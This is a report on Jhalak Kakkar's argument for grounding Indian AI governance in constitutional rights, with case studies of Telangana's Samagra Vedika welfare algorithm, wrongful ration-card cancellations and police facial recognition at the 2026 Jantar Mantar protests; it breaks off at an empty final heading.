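# Jhalak Kakkar on rights-based and accountable AI governance in India

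## Who Jhalak Kakkar is and why she starts from the Constitution

Jhalak Kakkar is an Indian lawyer who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and institutions that control how people build and use artificial intelligence. She directs the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG), a research centre on information law and policy at National Law University Delhi. Her central claim is that India should base its AI rules on the fundamental rights in Part III of the Constitution, and that the state should meet stricter duties than other users when it applies AI to its citizens. She made this case most fully in 2020, with co-author Nidhi Singh.

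In 2018 NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a national strategy that pushed for rapid adoption of AI. NITI Aayog's *Working Document* (2020), a draft on responsible AI, went to an expert consultation on 21 July 2020 and stayed open for comment until 20 August. In September the Department of Telecommunications published a discussion paper on an "Indian Artificial Intelligence Stack" (the AI Stack paper). It proposed five horizontal layers, for infrastructure, storage, compute, applications and data exchange, and a vertical layer for security and governance that cut across them. Kakkar and Singh addressed the vertical layer in *Comments to the Department of Telecom on the Discussion Paper*. Because their comments respond to the AI Stack paper point by point, a reader has to piece together some of their premises.

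### Career and texts

According to the Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) biography, *Jhalak M. Kakkar*, Kakkar began at PRS Legislative Research, a Delhi organisation that gives legislators non-partisan analysis of bills and budgets. She spent six years there and led its work with Members of Parliament. She took a master's degree in law at Harvard Law School and was a visiting researcher there, working on AI governance and the regulation of financial technology and blockchain. At CCG she ran the technology and society programme. She was Executive Director by April 2023, when *Inputs to the Global Digital Compact* (Punia, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2023) credited her as a reviewer and editor, and she signed a newspaper article as Executive Director in February 2026.

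The CCG biography and Tech Policy Press' *Jhalak M. Kakkar* list Kakkar as an expert member of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body, and of its working group on data governance. Neither page is dated, and the partnership merged its work with the OECD's in 2024, so the listings may be out of date.

Four texts make this argument. The earliest, dated September 2020, is the reply to the NITI Aayog draft from CCG at National Law University Delhi. *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi* lists it without an author, so it is safer to treat it as the centre's position than as Kakkar's own, although she and Singh later drew heavily on it. She and Singh then published a three-part blog series, "Building an AI governance framework for India", on 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2020. Their October 2020 comments on the AI Stack paper are by far the most detailed of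 the four texts. In *Response to Call for Inputs*, they restated the argument for the UN human rights office, with more on privacy. That response cites the last blog post and treats the Personal Data Protection Bill of 2019 as pending, so it dates from between late 2020 and August 2022, when the government withdrew the bill.

### The rights in question

Article 14 forbids the state to deny any person, including foreigners, equality before the law or the equal protection of the laws. Kakkar and Singh read the article as also requiring the state to treat people differently where their situations differ. For example, a rule that every applicant must file online treats everyone alike but shuts out people without internet access.

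Article 15 forbids the state to discriminate on grounds of religion, race, caste, sex or place of birth. Article 19 gives citizens freedoms including speech, peaceful assembly and association, which the state may restrict by law only within reasonable limits and for listed purposes. Under Article 21, the state may take away a person's life or liberty only through a procedure laid down by law. In its 2017 *Puttaswamy* judgment, the Supreme Court read a right to privacy into Article 21 and the rest of Part III. Kakkar and Singh summarise the right to privacy of personal information as one of autonomy, choice and control.

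Much of Kakkar's case depends on courts being able to enforce these articles. Someone who thinks the state has breached one can go straight to a High Court or the Supreme Court, and the judges can strike down the law or order the officials to stop.

### From rights to regulation

Kakkar and Singh begin their argument with the harm AI can cause. An AI system learns from existing records, and Indian records come from a society with caste discrimination, gender discrimination and deep economic inequality. They warn that if the state uses such a system to decide whom to prosecute, detain or sentence, the system may reinforce discrimination on the grounds that Article 15 lists. Surveillance software also puts privacy and free expression at risk.

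The two authors acknowledge that human officials are biased too, but argue that the same bias has a larger effect inside a software system and is not subject to the legal oversight and social pressure that restrain people. Outsiders often cannot see why a system produced a given decision. Some systems also keep learning while in use, so a regulator that checks only the original design will miss later changes.

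Ethical principles for AI usually name a value without specifying how far anyone must uphold it. By 2020 governments, companies and international bodies had produced a great many such principles, which Kakkar and Singh compile in an appendix, and the AI Stack paper spoke of following internationally agreed ones. Kakkar and Singh quote the Montreal Declaration of 2018, under which AI should "help eliminate relationships of domination between groups and people". A ministry about to buy fraud-detection software cannot tell from that sentence whether the software complies. Kakkar and Singh never put the objection this bluntly, but their demand that the standard of equality and privacy be compatible with constitutional thresholds presupposes it.

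Constitutional law gives more guidance on this point. It names the prohibited grounds of discrimination, and courts have interpreted it for decades. For privacy, it has a test of legality, legitimate aim and proportionality, also from *Puttaswamy*. Kakkar and Singh therefore conclude that Indian AI rules must "strictly comply" with Part III as the Supreme Court interprets it. They keep five of the international principles (safety and reliability; equality, inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability) but want Indian law to define what each one requires.

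They also use the argument against a narrower, technical answer. The 2018 national strategy proposed finding biases in datasets, assessing their effect and reducing them. The two authors call this a useful start but say it overlooks where the data come from. They describe AI as a socio-technical system, meaning that its effects depend on both its code and the society that supplies its data and uses it. An engineer can rebalance a dataset, but someone still has to decide what a fair result would be, and the two authors think the Constitution already provides part of the answer.

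Few people in this debate denied that the Constitution applies. *Comments on NITI AAYOG Working Document*, from the Centre for Internet and Society, another Indian research centre, read the NITI Aayog draft as acknowledging that responsible AI must fulfil constitutional responsibilities. The open question was how much this acknowledgement would affect the standards officials later wrote.

Constitutional law is less exact on that question than the argument requires. Article 15 mentions caste, but it doesn't specify how many more errors a system may make about one caste than about another. Its text also targets discrimination on grounds "only" of the listed traits, whereas software can use a home address as a stand-in for caste or class without recording either. The Supreme Court narrowed this second gap in 2021, after the main texts had appeared, but the first remains. In *Nitisha v Union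 of India*, a case about women army officers, the Court accepted that criteria that look neutral can amount to indirect discrimination. The Constitution's advantage over an ethics list therefore probably lies more in the courts than in its text. A person with a grievance can take it to a judge, who must decide and give reasons, and the standard becomes more precise case by case. This process is slow, and regulators still have to set most of the numerical limits.

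### The design that follows

The framework would cover every product and service that uses AI, with a definition precise enough to apply and flexible enough to remain usable as the technology changes. Government use would face a higher threshold. Kakkar and Singh took the idea of graded duties from Europe. The European Commission's 2020 white paper sorted AI applications by sector and intended use, and treated use by public bodies as high-risk. Germany's Data Ethics Commission proposed five levels, from no regulation at level one to a complete ban at level five. Kakkar and Singh illustrate the five levels, in ascending order, with vending machines, dynamic pricing in online shops, personalised prices, credit scoring and lethal autonomous weapons.

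They argue that India should "at the very least" consider stricter rules for government institutions, especially where their use of AI directly affects fundamental rights. Their examples are policing and surveillance, criminal sentencing, predicting reoffending, and distributing welfare benefits. The evidence they cite is largely American. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2016 that COMPAS, a tool US courts used to estimate a defendant's likelihood of reoffending, was biased against Black defendants. Virginia Eubanks described in her 2018 book *Automating Inequality* how automated welfare decisions hurt poor Americans. These cases show what kind of harm to expect, but not how common it is in India.

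They say they single out the state because a government system can damage the rights of a broad cross-section of citizens at once. Another reason, which they don't state, is that a person denied a ration card has no other government to apply to, whereas a person turned down for a loan can try another lender.

Still, the German scale shows that who uses a system is only a rough guide to its danger. Credit scoring is at level four with no government involved, while a ministry's translation tool might belong near the bottom. The qualifier about fundamental rights separates most of the high-risk uses from the rest, so a regulator could drop the word "government" and still catch nearly every case on the list. But that would lose the constitutional point that the state already owes these duties. In general, the two describe the higher threshold only as closer scrutiny of a system's design and deployment.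 For benefits, they are more specific and want a person to review the system's decision before it takes effect.

Kakkar and Singh want one overarching framework of principles for AI, which sector regulators would apply with technical support that the state would have to build. Financial regulators in India had already begun to develop their own approach, and Kakkar and Singh welcome this because sector regulators know their fields. But regulators working separately may produce divergent rules, which leaves firms uncertain and fragments the national approach, and a regulator that understands banking may not understand machine learning. The AI Stack paper also aimed at uniformity, through technical standards, and suggested a certification service for providers of critical AI in sectors such as health and finance. Kakkar and Singh thought it left too much undiscussed. Existing statutes would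 also need amendment. The Motor Vehicles Act of 1988, for example, regulates drivers, which self-driving cars don't have.

The last element concerns systems that move from one society to another. The NITI Aayog draft presented India as an "AI Garage" that would develop systems for 40% of the world, and India was also likely to import systems from the United States, the European Union and China. Either way, a system would operate among people its designers had not had in mind. The same thing can happen within one country. The AI Stack paper suggested that AI could relieve the shortage of doctors in rural areas, and Kakkar and Singh ask whether such a system would be trained on data from rural clinics or from well-equipped specialist hospitals in cities. They call for Indian standards and procedures to establish that a system is safe where people will use it. This is perhaps the most practical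 consequence of the socio-technical view, because it means that a foreign certificate or a good benchmark score is not enough.

### Private firms

Fundamental rights chiefly bind the state, but private companies build and run much of the world's AI. Rules based on the Constitution may therefore have no basis where a bank, a hospital chain or an online platform uses AI. The comments on the AI Stack paper partly reflect this limit, listing violations of fundamental rights as a risk of deployments "by the State", yet they propose a framework for all AI.

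A welfare department that buys its software from a contractor is still part of the state and has the same duties no matter who wrote the code. For purely private uses, Kakkar and Singh turn to consumer protection and product liability. India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 already lets consumers claim compensation for harm from a defective product, and they think many of its provisions could extend to AI. They call for a detailed study of how well the current rules work and what Parliament should add, including a possible change to the burden of proof, since an injured consumer may be unable to show where an opaque system went wrong.

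This works well for their main example, a self-driving car that crashes because its object recognition fails, but badly for another case in the same document, Amazon's recruiting tool. Amazon trained the tool on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and it came to favour male candidates. The company eventually shelved it. A woman whom such a tool ranks low has bought nothing and suffered no physical injury, so consumer law gives her little help. Labour law might give her more, but that is not the answer they develop.

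The Supreme Court has since held, in *Kaushal Kishor v State of Uttar Pradesh* (January 2023), that people can enforce the rights in Articles 19 and 21 against private parties as well as against the state. Four of the five judges agreed on this point, and Justice B.V. Nagarathna dissented. The ruling helps Kakkar's approach on privacy and speech, but it does not extend to Articles 14 and 15, the equality rights on which the complaint about biased software mostly rests. One clause of Article 15 does bind private owners, but it concerns access to places such as shops, restaurants and hotels. The majority also did not work out in any detail which duties a private company owes to whom.

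The proposed framework implies a better reply. The Constitution can shape the rules firms follow even if firms owe no constitutional duties. Parliament can write a standard of equality or privacy into a statute that binds everyone, as it does in other fields. On this reading, Part III provides standards for private AI and enforceable claims against the state, and the higher threshold for government reflects that difference. The drawback is that private duties then depend on Parliament's willingness to act.

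### Statements since 2023

Kakkar returned to AI regulation in general terms in February 2026. She and her CCG colleague Shashank Mohan wrote an article for the Hindustan Times, timed for the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. *Unique opportunity for India to cement new global model of AI governance* (2026) repeats several of the older concerns. Kakkar and Mohan warn of inscrutable decisions in public welfare and of harm without redress. They object that companies in richer countries deploy systems in the Global South without training or testing them for local conditions. They ask India to press for transparency, accountability and a formal role for vulnerable communities in designing AI systems. The article also covers new topics, including data-labelling workers and data centres' water use.

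The article does not appeal to the Constitution or to fundamental rights, perhaps because Indian constitutional law binds no other government at a summit. The Centre for Communication Governance (CCG) took a similar approach in a 2026 submission to the United Nations. *Written Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* asks for "rights-based and accountable AI governance" and grounds it in international human rights, but it gives the position of a coalition that CCG leads with the Global Network Initiative. Kakkar was a reviewer of *Operationalising AI safety*, a CCG report (Dash, Choudaha and colleagues, 2026). She neither retracts nor restates the constitutional argument in these documents, so it is fairest to date it to 2020 and the UN response that followed.

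On 11 June 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, indicated that India might depart from its earlier stated approach to governing AI, according to Nadkarni (2026) in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

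## Automated decisions on food rations and other benefits

In their October 2020 comments on the AI Stack paper, Kakkar and Singh use the southern state of Telangana to show how AI could cut people off from a service they depend on, in this case India's Public Distribution System (PDS), which supplies subsidised food to eligible households. Telangana ran its PDS on Aadhaar, the national identity number, which the government ties to each holder's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. At the ration shop, a device scans the cardholder's finger or eye and checks it against the Aadhaar records. The state had also begun to use AI and data analytics linked to these devices when making decisions about distribution.

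Kakkar and Singh thought the system had some potential, but they named three risks. It could carry caste and class bias, and it could classify poor households as not poor. People could also go without food if the internet connection failed. For this last risk, they cite a 2019 newspaper report from Jharkhand, another state.

A failed connection stops a woman from collecting her rations even though nobody disputes that she is entitled to them, and a paper register at the shop would mostly solve this problem. If she is wrongly classified as not poor, she loses the entitlement itself. Aadhaar can't correct that error because it only establishes who she is.

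### Six routes for bias

Kakkar and Singh draw on a 2018 Council of Europe study, and on work by the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, for six ways in which AI comes to discriminate:

- **Target and labels.** Designers have to turn a vague aim into something software can measure. If an employer defines a "good" employee partly by punctuality, the system may mark down people who commute from poorer suburbs.
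- **Biased training data.** The system learns from discriminatory decisions or from a skewed sample, and repeats the pattern.
- **Biased collection.** Police who watch minority neighbourhoods more closely record more crime there.
- **Choice of features.** The facts that designers select may be too coarse to separate cases that differ in reality.
- **Proxies.** Developers delete a protected trait such as race, and the system picks up the same information from another field, such as an address.
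- **Deliberate discrimination.** A state or company builds or uses the system in order to discriminate.

Biased collection is one cause of biased training data, so the list works better as a set of places to check than as a strict classification.

An example with invented figures shows how the choice of features can disadvantage a community. A food department wants software to find cardholders who are not poor, so it flags any household that uses more than 200 units of electricity a month. A family of ten sharing one meter uses 240 units, or 24 per person. A retired couple with savings uses 150, or 75 per person. The software flags the family but not the couple. If households in one community tend to be larger, that community will lose more cards, even though every meter reading is correct and nobody has entered anyone's caste or religion.

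### Why cleaning the data is not enough

The dataset in this example contains no error to correct, which is one reason to doubt that NITI Aayog's 2018 plan to reduce bias in datasets would be enough. Kakkar and Singh's own objection is broader. They argue that the data come from an unequal society, which means that even accurate records can carry inequality into the software. They also note that marginalised communities have long been at the edge of data collection. An engineer can give more weight to the few records that exist for a group, but cannot recover a household that no official ever recorded.

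This adds questions that data cleaning would miss, such as who chose the system's aim and who is absent from the records. It also leads Kakkar and Singh to propose that developers document how they selected the data and how they built, trained and tested the system. They suggest involving social scientists and monitoring the system's effects on different communities after release.

The argument is much less specific about what a fair system would look like. Kakkar and Singh ask for datasets that don't over-represent or under-represent anyone in the population. That is itself a technical correction, and a representative dataset would reproduce the inequality they object to. They also don't settle whether a ration system should aim for equal error rates across castes or for the fewest wrongly excluded families overall. These aims can conflict, and an official writing a tender would have to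 choose between them.

They also could not see how central control of data, the AI Stack paper's remedy for bias, would make a system fairer or more accurate. By then, Telangana had spent four years on a related idea, linking the state's databases.

### Samagra Vedika

Samagra Vedika is software that combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each resident. Posidex Technologies, a private company, built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police. Telangana tried it on ration cards that year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018. India's finance ministry praised it in the 2019 Economic Survey, according to Amnesty International (2024). Kakkar and Singh do not mention it in their passage on Telangana, and they describe the state's use of AI as preliminary. They were right about the kind of harm to expect, but the state had already cancelled the ration cards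 now in dispute by the time they wrote.

Most of the public evidence comes from Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024), a year-long investigation by Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian journalism group. The reporters conducted more than a dozen interviews with officials, activists and excluded people, read bidding records and filed information requests. They visited three of the roughly ten families named in a court petition and confirmed that the software had wrongly tagged all three.

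To qualify for a card, a family had to earn less than 150,000 rupees a year in the countryside or 200,000 in a city. It could not own a car or a business, and no member could have a regular job. Samagra Vedika searched the databases for signs that a family broke one of these rules.

Because the databases spell names and addresses differently, the software has to estimate which records belong to the same person. Amnesty International explains that this technique, called entity resolution, starts by cleaning the records and grouping similar ones, so the software doesn't have to compare every pair. The software then scores pairs for similarity, apparently using name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name, and finally clusters the records that seem to describe one person. The state had more than 380 million records to work with.

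Someone must decide how high a score counts as a match. A low threshold merges the records of different people and so takes cards from eligible families. A high threshold lets more ineligible claimants through. Developers often choose the threshold by giving each error a cost and minimising the total:

total cost = *a* × (families wrongly excluded) + *b* × (families wrongly included)

If a department counts only its own spending, wrongly excluding a family costs it nothing, so *a* is zero and the cheapest threshold is the one that excludes everybody. No department would go that far, but counting this way gives it a financial reason to exclude more families. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, told the reporters that a state also has to find enough fraud to justify the price of the software. Neither Telangana nor Posidex has disclosed how they set the threshold.

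### The cancelled cards

The investigation found that between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications, all without notice. Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* puts the cancellations at 2.1 million. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all the cancellations, because the state did not use it on ration cards before 2016.

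S.Q. Masood, a social activist, challenged the cancellations. The Telangana High Court dismissed his petition in March 2021 on the ground that the Covid lockdown had ended. He appealed, and in the Supreme Court of India's order in *S Q Masood versus State of Telangana* (2022), two judges told the state to check all the cards cancelled under a 2016 central government directive by field verification. They also required the state's top civil servant to explain what field checks, if any, officials had made before cancelling. The investigation gives the results up to July 2022:

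| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Cancelled cards covered by the order | about 1.9 million |
| Applications for re-verification | 491,899 |
| Applications processed | 205,734 |
| Applications approved | 15,471 |

The approvals show that more than 15,000 households should have had a card and did not. They make up 7.5% of the applications processed, and the reporters conclude that the state wrongly rejected at least that share of cards. The figures don't quite support that conclusion, because about 1.4 million cards drew no application. Some of their holders may have died, moved away or known that they did not qualify, while others may never have heard about the re-verification. The 7.5% also assumes that officials were right whenever they turned a family down a second time.

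The state had previously said that the software assigned a car or house to the wrong person in under 5% of all cases, and that it had corrected most of those errors. The 7.5% figure measures something different, so it does not directly refute the state's claim.

The case also tests Kakkar's reliance on the courts. The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards* reported that the state had used a computer algorithm to cancel the cards and that the judges noted 17 parameters. But their written order concerns the lack of a hearing and does not mention software. The petitioners won a remedy for some families, but the order set no standard for the designers of future systems.

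### Errors by software, records and officials

The best-documented case involves two separate failures. Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad who peels garlic for a living, lost her card in 2016. Officials left her renewal application pending for four years and rejected it in 2021 because the Samagra Vedika software had wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Whoever set the software's matching threshold was partly responsible for that error. After a non-profit helped her trace the car's real owner, officials accepted that the match was wrong but refused her again, this time because they themselves wrongly believed her family earned too much.

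Administrators were also responsible for cancelling cards without notice. According to The Hans India's *Telangana High Court finds fault with cancellation of ration sop*, High Court judges remarked that the state had not followed the cancellation procedure. The hearing was about Covid cash aid of 1,500 rupees, which the state had denied to people with cancelled cards.

Faulty records can do similar damage even if the matching works. The Reporters' Collective's *AI Series* recounts how a government database in the northern state of Haryana listed thousands of living people as dead, and they lost their pensions. Some cases could be either kind of error. Maher Bee's family missed out on benefits because of a car they did not own, and her husband cannot drive because polio paralysed his leg. The published evidence does not show whether the software picked the wrong man or the vehicle register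 was wrong.

Officials working without such software also make mistakes. India's national auditor, the CAG, surveyed 480 recipients of a Telangana pension for *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme* and found that 32 (7%) were ineligible by their own account. It also found missing or poor proof of payment where local officials had used their own biometrics to draw people's pensions.

The state defends Samagra Vedika by pointing to this sort of history. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior civil servant in its IT department, told the reporters that in-person verification had been opaque and had led to corruption. He called the new system transparent and accountable, and said that departments had tested it on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy". He may be right about the old system, but the state has not published the tests of the new one. It also refused to release the source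 code or the data formats, saying that the company had rights over them.

This evidence clearly confirms only one of Kakkar and Singh's three risks, that poor families are classified as not poor. Whether the system is biased by caste or class remains an open question. None of the six routes quite covers a mix-up between two men with similar names. Such a mix-up could happen to anyone, though it might happen more often in communities where many people share a few names. Amnesty International suspected that the system excluded some groups disproportionately. It planned to test this by running invented records through EntityMatch, Posidex's general matching product, but the software cost too much. Amnesty's account of the harm therefore relies on the same reporting and does not independently confirm it.

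### Human review

Kakkar and Singh say a person should review benefits decisions before they take effect, which is stricter than what they ask of other systems. They say a self-driving car needs someone who can intervene in real time, and that for many other systems it is enough if a person can review a decision when a user complains.

Telangana's formal process for new applications came close to this rule. Officials had to look at the software's result before deciding, and they could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. But the reporters found that officials often followed the software's result even after a family had proved it wrong.

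The procedure probably encouraged officials to agree with the software. An official who disagreed with it had to justify the decision, and could expect the blame if the family turned out to own a car. The state had also bought the software partly to stop officials from using their discretion corruptly, so an official who overruled it could look corrupt.

Kakkar and Singh's rule does not deal with this pressure. They list "automation bias" among the causes of exclusion, but they use the term for automated results that override social and cultural differences, such as beauty filters that default to European features. Psychologists use it for people's tendency to trust a machine over their own judgement, which is the problem here. For a review to be useful, the official would have to see the matched record as well as the automated result, and give reasons even for agreeing with that result.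 The review would also have to include contacting the family before cancelling a card. In Bismillah Bee's case, the vehicle's registration number was enough to find the real owner.

If each review took 20 minutes, reviewing 1.9 million cancelled cards would take roughly 630,000 hours, or more than 300 working years. Spread over several years, the staffing cost seems affordable for a state that distributes food to some 28 million people.

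### Developments since 2024

In January 2024 Telangana's new government invited applications for ration cards and used the same technology to process them, according to The South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* explains that two women whom the High Court had found eligible in November 2023 still had to wait for these new cards. UNI (2025) reported that in May 2025 a state minister told officials to check cards physically "wherever necessary" and deactivate ineligible ones, and promised that no genuine beneficiary would lose out.

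Other states, including Haryana, Tamil Nadu and Karnataka, have built similar systems. Across India, states have deleted 24.9 million ration cards since 2020, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years*. They deleted cards for various reasons, so the total is not a count of errors. India Development Review's *India's digital welfare system is quietly eroding people's basic rights* argues that wrongful exclusions are predictable where governments build systems to control beneficiaries and neglect ways to correct mistakes. The article's view is close to Kakkar and Singh's socio-technical one, but it blames administrative priorities more than biased data.

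In August 2026, Telangana launched smart ration cards with QR codes for 10.5 million families (Hindustan Times, *Telangana CM Reddy launches smart ration cards for 10.5 million families*, 2026). The codes don't help families the state has wrongly removed from the ration rolls, though they may make the cards easier to use.

In May 2026 Telangana's chief minister, A. Revanth Reddy, ordered officials to prepare a Unified Card for every resident, backed by AI-based profiling of all the benefits each person receives. Telangana Today's *Unified Card for every citizen of Telangana to track welfare benefits* (2026) lists "to eliminate human interface" among his aims. He may only have meant that people should not have to deal with a slow or corrupt clerk. If he meant that nobody should check the software's decisions, the plan contradicts Kakkar and Singh's recommendation of human review.

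Reddy also wants to add the results of a state caste survey to the profiles. Kakkar and Singh warn that giving a system access to protected traits can bias its decisions. But the same data would let the state check whether wrongful cancellations affect some castes more than others.

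## Facial recognition by police and other public bodies

Facial recognition software converts an image of a face into a set of measurements, called a template, and compares it with stored templates. It can verify a claimed identity by checking one face against one stored image, or identify a stranger by searching a whole database. A woman who walks past a police camera may never learn that software compared her face with a list of suspects. Kakkar and Singh's 2020 comments mainly concern identification in public places, and their Indian example is the National Automated Facial Recognition System.

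### The national system

The National Crime Records Bureau, which keeps India's central police records, invited bids for the system in June 2019. Sinha (2024), in *The Landscape of Facial Recognition Technologies in India*, describes two intended uses. An officer could photograph a suspect and have the local station search for the face in a central collection in Delhi. The bureau also wanted to connect the software to CCTV cameras across the country, which would have let police identify passers-by in real time. The images in the central collection would come from passport and child-welfare databases as well as police files.

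After civil society groups objected, the bureau ruled out the CCTV connection in its revised tender of June 2020, which Kakkar and Singh cite, but added images and videos from crime scenes as a source. Sinha sees a possible conflict between these two changes, presumably because such videos often come from CCTV. The Home Ministry told Parliament that the system would use only police records to identify suspects, bodies and missing people, according to Biometric Update's *India authorizes roll out of automated biometric facial recognition in police investigations*. Biometric Update's *Bids for India's national biometric facial recognition system pushed back* reports that the bureau had postponed the deadline for bids ten times by August 2020.

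Reuters' *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* (2022) described a nationwide roll-out as under way. It is unclear how much of the system in the tender now works, but the state has acquired similar abilities by other means. NATGRID, a platform that gives security agencies access to government and private databases, gained a tool called Gandiva in December 2025. Gandiva can match a suspect's photograph against those databases, according to SFLC.in's *Artificial Intelligence and Surveillance in India*. City and state police have also connected facial recognition to their own cameras, so the bureau's promise about CCTV matters less than it seemed to in 2020.

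### Conditions short of a ban

Kakkar and Singh want the government to consult the public more broadly before it deploys facial recognition in public places. They say it should deploy such systems, "if at all", only in specific contexts, for a particular purpose and in compliance with the *Puttaswamy* judgment, and should consider how accurate and fair the technology currently is. They also warn of a "chilling effect", in which people who expect the state to identify them may hold back from speaking or gathering.

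The words "if at all" allow a consultation to end in a decision not to deploy facial recognition, but they are not a call for a complete ban. Kakkar and Singh cite Amnesty International's June 2020 call for a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance as a sign of worldwide concern, without endorsing it. Under their wording, police could probably search one railway station for a kidnapped child if a law allowed it. Permanently scanning every commuter in case one of them is wanted would be much harder to defend as a particular purpose.

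The European Union's AI Act goes further, prohibiting police from identifying people in public in real time except to find victims of abduction or trafficking, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or locate a suspect in a serious crime. *Surveillance without statute*, a Bar and Bench column by the law graduate Akshat Singh, notes that even these uses need a judge's prior approval.

Kakkar discussed the subject again in October 2021 at PrivacyNama, a conference on privacy regulation. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition in India*, she said that the legality of any biometric technology the government deploys is ambiguous, and called for disclosure of how biometric data are stored and processed. Her remark about legality is broader than the 2020 passage because it would also cover fingerprint scanners in ration shops. The article summarises her contribution in one sentence and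 does not give her reasons. It also mentions judges' reluctance to enforce *Puttaswamy*, but as a panel topic rather than as her view.

The disclosure Kakkar requests would help courts, because a judge can hardly decide whether the intrusion is proportionate without knowing which database police search or how long they keep the images.

### The Puttaswamy test at Jantar Mantar

Kakkar and Singh take three conditions for state intrusions on privacy from the 2017 judgment: an enabling law, a legitimate aim, and proportionality, which they define as a rational connection between the aim and the means. They add a fourth from Justice Sanjay Kishan Kaul's separate opinion, "procedural guarantees against abuse of such interference". Kaul was one of nine judges, so a government lawyer might dispute that this condition is binding.

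They did not work through the conditions for a particular deployment. The Delhi case below came almost six years later, and the conclusions about it are not theirs.

In July 2026 a group called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led student protests at Jantar Mantar, a protest site in central Delhi, over leaked examination papers. The Pioneer's *Delhi Police deploy facial recognition system at Jantar Mantar* (2026) reported that police had put four facial recognition units at entrances and exits and linked them to the police database. According to Roy's *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests*, police later told the Supreme Court that the system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records between 20 and 26 July.

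The police case is weakest on the requirement for an enabling law. The News Minute's *Explained* traces the authority for Delhi's system to an order that Delhi Police issued on 9 June 2022, which allows the use of facial recognition to identify "suspected individuals or known criminals". If the police can meet the requirement by issuing an order to themselves, it does not restrain them. They have a better argument about the stored images, because the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets them take and keep the photographs and biometrics of people they arrest. But scanning everyone at a protest for a resemblance to a suspect's photograph is a different power from keeping the photograph.

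The national system has the same problem. Sinha reports that the bureau relied on cabinet approval, which Marda (2020), in *View*, identifies as a cabinet note from 2009. Both reject it as a legal basis because a cabinet decision is not an act of Parliament.

Police can easily show a legitimate aim. They said they wanted to keep public order and protect life and property, and a crowd of that kind can attract people who intend violence.

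Proportionality is a closer question. Under Kakkar and Singh's definition the police would probably pass, because a camera at the gate is a rational way to look for wanted people. Sinha's stricter version also requires that the measure be the least restrictive of the equally effective options and not harm people's rights disproportionately. The choice of list matters a great deal under this version, because the police could have searched only for people with outstanding warrants. They searched much more widely, although someone with an old police record and no warrant has the same right to attend a protest as anybody else. According to Civilsdaily's *Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, 1,884 of the 2,873 matches fell outside the named serious offences.

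In the police's favour, using four units at one site for about a week is far narrower than running a permanent citywide network, and might fit Kakkar and Singh's "specific contexts". It fits "a particular purpose" less well, because looking for anyone with a record at a protest comes close to a general search.

As for procedural guarantees, police say they act on a match only after officers check it in the field. Civilsdaily notes that no published standard or deadline governs these checks, and that nobody tells people when the system flags them. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained replies showing that Delhi Police made no privacy assessment before introducing the technology. On this evidence, the deployment fails the first condition and probably the last.

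### False matches and missed matches

A false match links a person to someone else's record, and a missed match occurs when the software fails to recognise someone on the list. A stricter threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, as with Samagra Vedika's matching of records.

Suppose 100,000 people attend a rally and 20 of them are on a watchlist of 1,000. These invented figures compare two settings:

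| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unlisted people wrongly matched | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Share of listed people missed | 10% | 30% |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 14 |
| Missed matches | 2 | 6 |
| False matches | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 15% | 58% |

With the looser setting, the software correctly raises no alert for about 99.9% of unlisted people, but most of its alerts are still wrong because unlisted people outnumber listed ones by about 5,000 to one. A longer list makes this worse because the software compares each face with every entry. A list of 300,000 gives a passer-by 300 times as many chances to resemble somebody on it as a list of 1,000. Official and press accounts collected by The News Minute put Delhi's database at between 20,000 and 350,000 records.

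A well-run system can do much better than the example. London's police reported one false alert from almost half a million faces scanned in the district of Croydon, though Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the police have not released the full evaluation.

Delhi's results look much worse. According to Sankpal's *Delhi Police Facial Recognition Flaw*, Indian Express reporters checked police, jail and court records for 205 of the 2,873 people flagged at Jantar Mantar and found that at least 25 (12%) had been in prison at the time. The reporters chose people accused of murder, attempted murder, rape and sexual offences against children, who are more likely than others to be in jail, so the percentage can't be applied to everyone flagged.

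Even within the sample, 12% is probably too low. The check reveals an error only when the wrongly matched record belongs to a prisoner. If a third of the people on the list accused of such crimes were in jail, and false matches were spread randomly among them, 25 prisoners would imply about 75 false matches among the 205. But the errors may not have been random. The system flagged 21 of the 25 on one day, 25 July, possibly because of a problem with a camera or a setting.

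Delhi Police treat a similarity score above 80% as a positive match. The score measures how alike two face templates are, not the probability that they belong to the same person. The error rate depends on the software, the cameras and the list of faces searched, and police have not published tests that measure it.

Better software would not make the deployment lawful, because even a system that never erred would need an enabling law. Greater accuracy would also make the system more useful to an official who wanted a list of everyone at a protest. In *Glukhin v Russia* (2023), Moscow's police had used facial recognition to find a peaceful protester. They had the right man, but the European Court of Human Rights still held that they had violated his rights to private life and free expression.

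### The authorities' case

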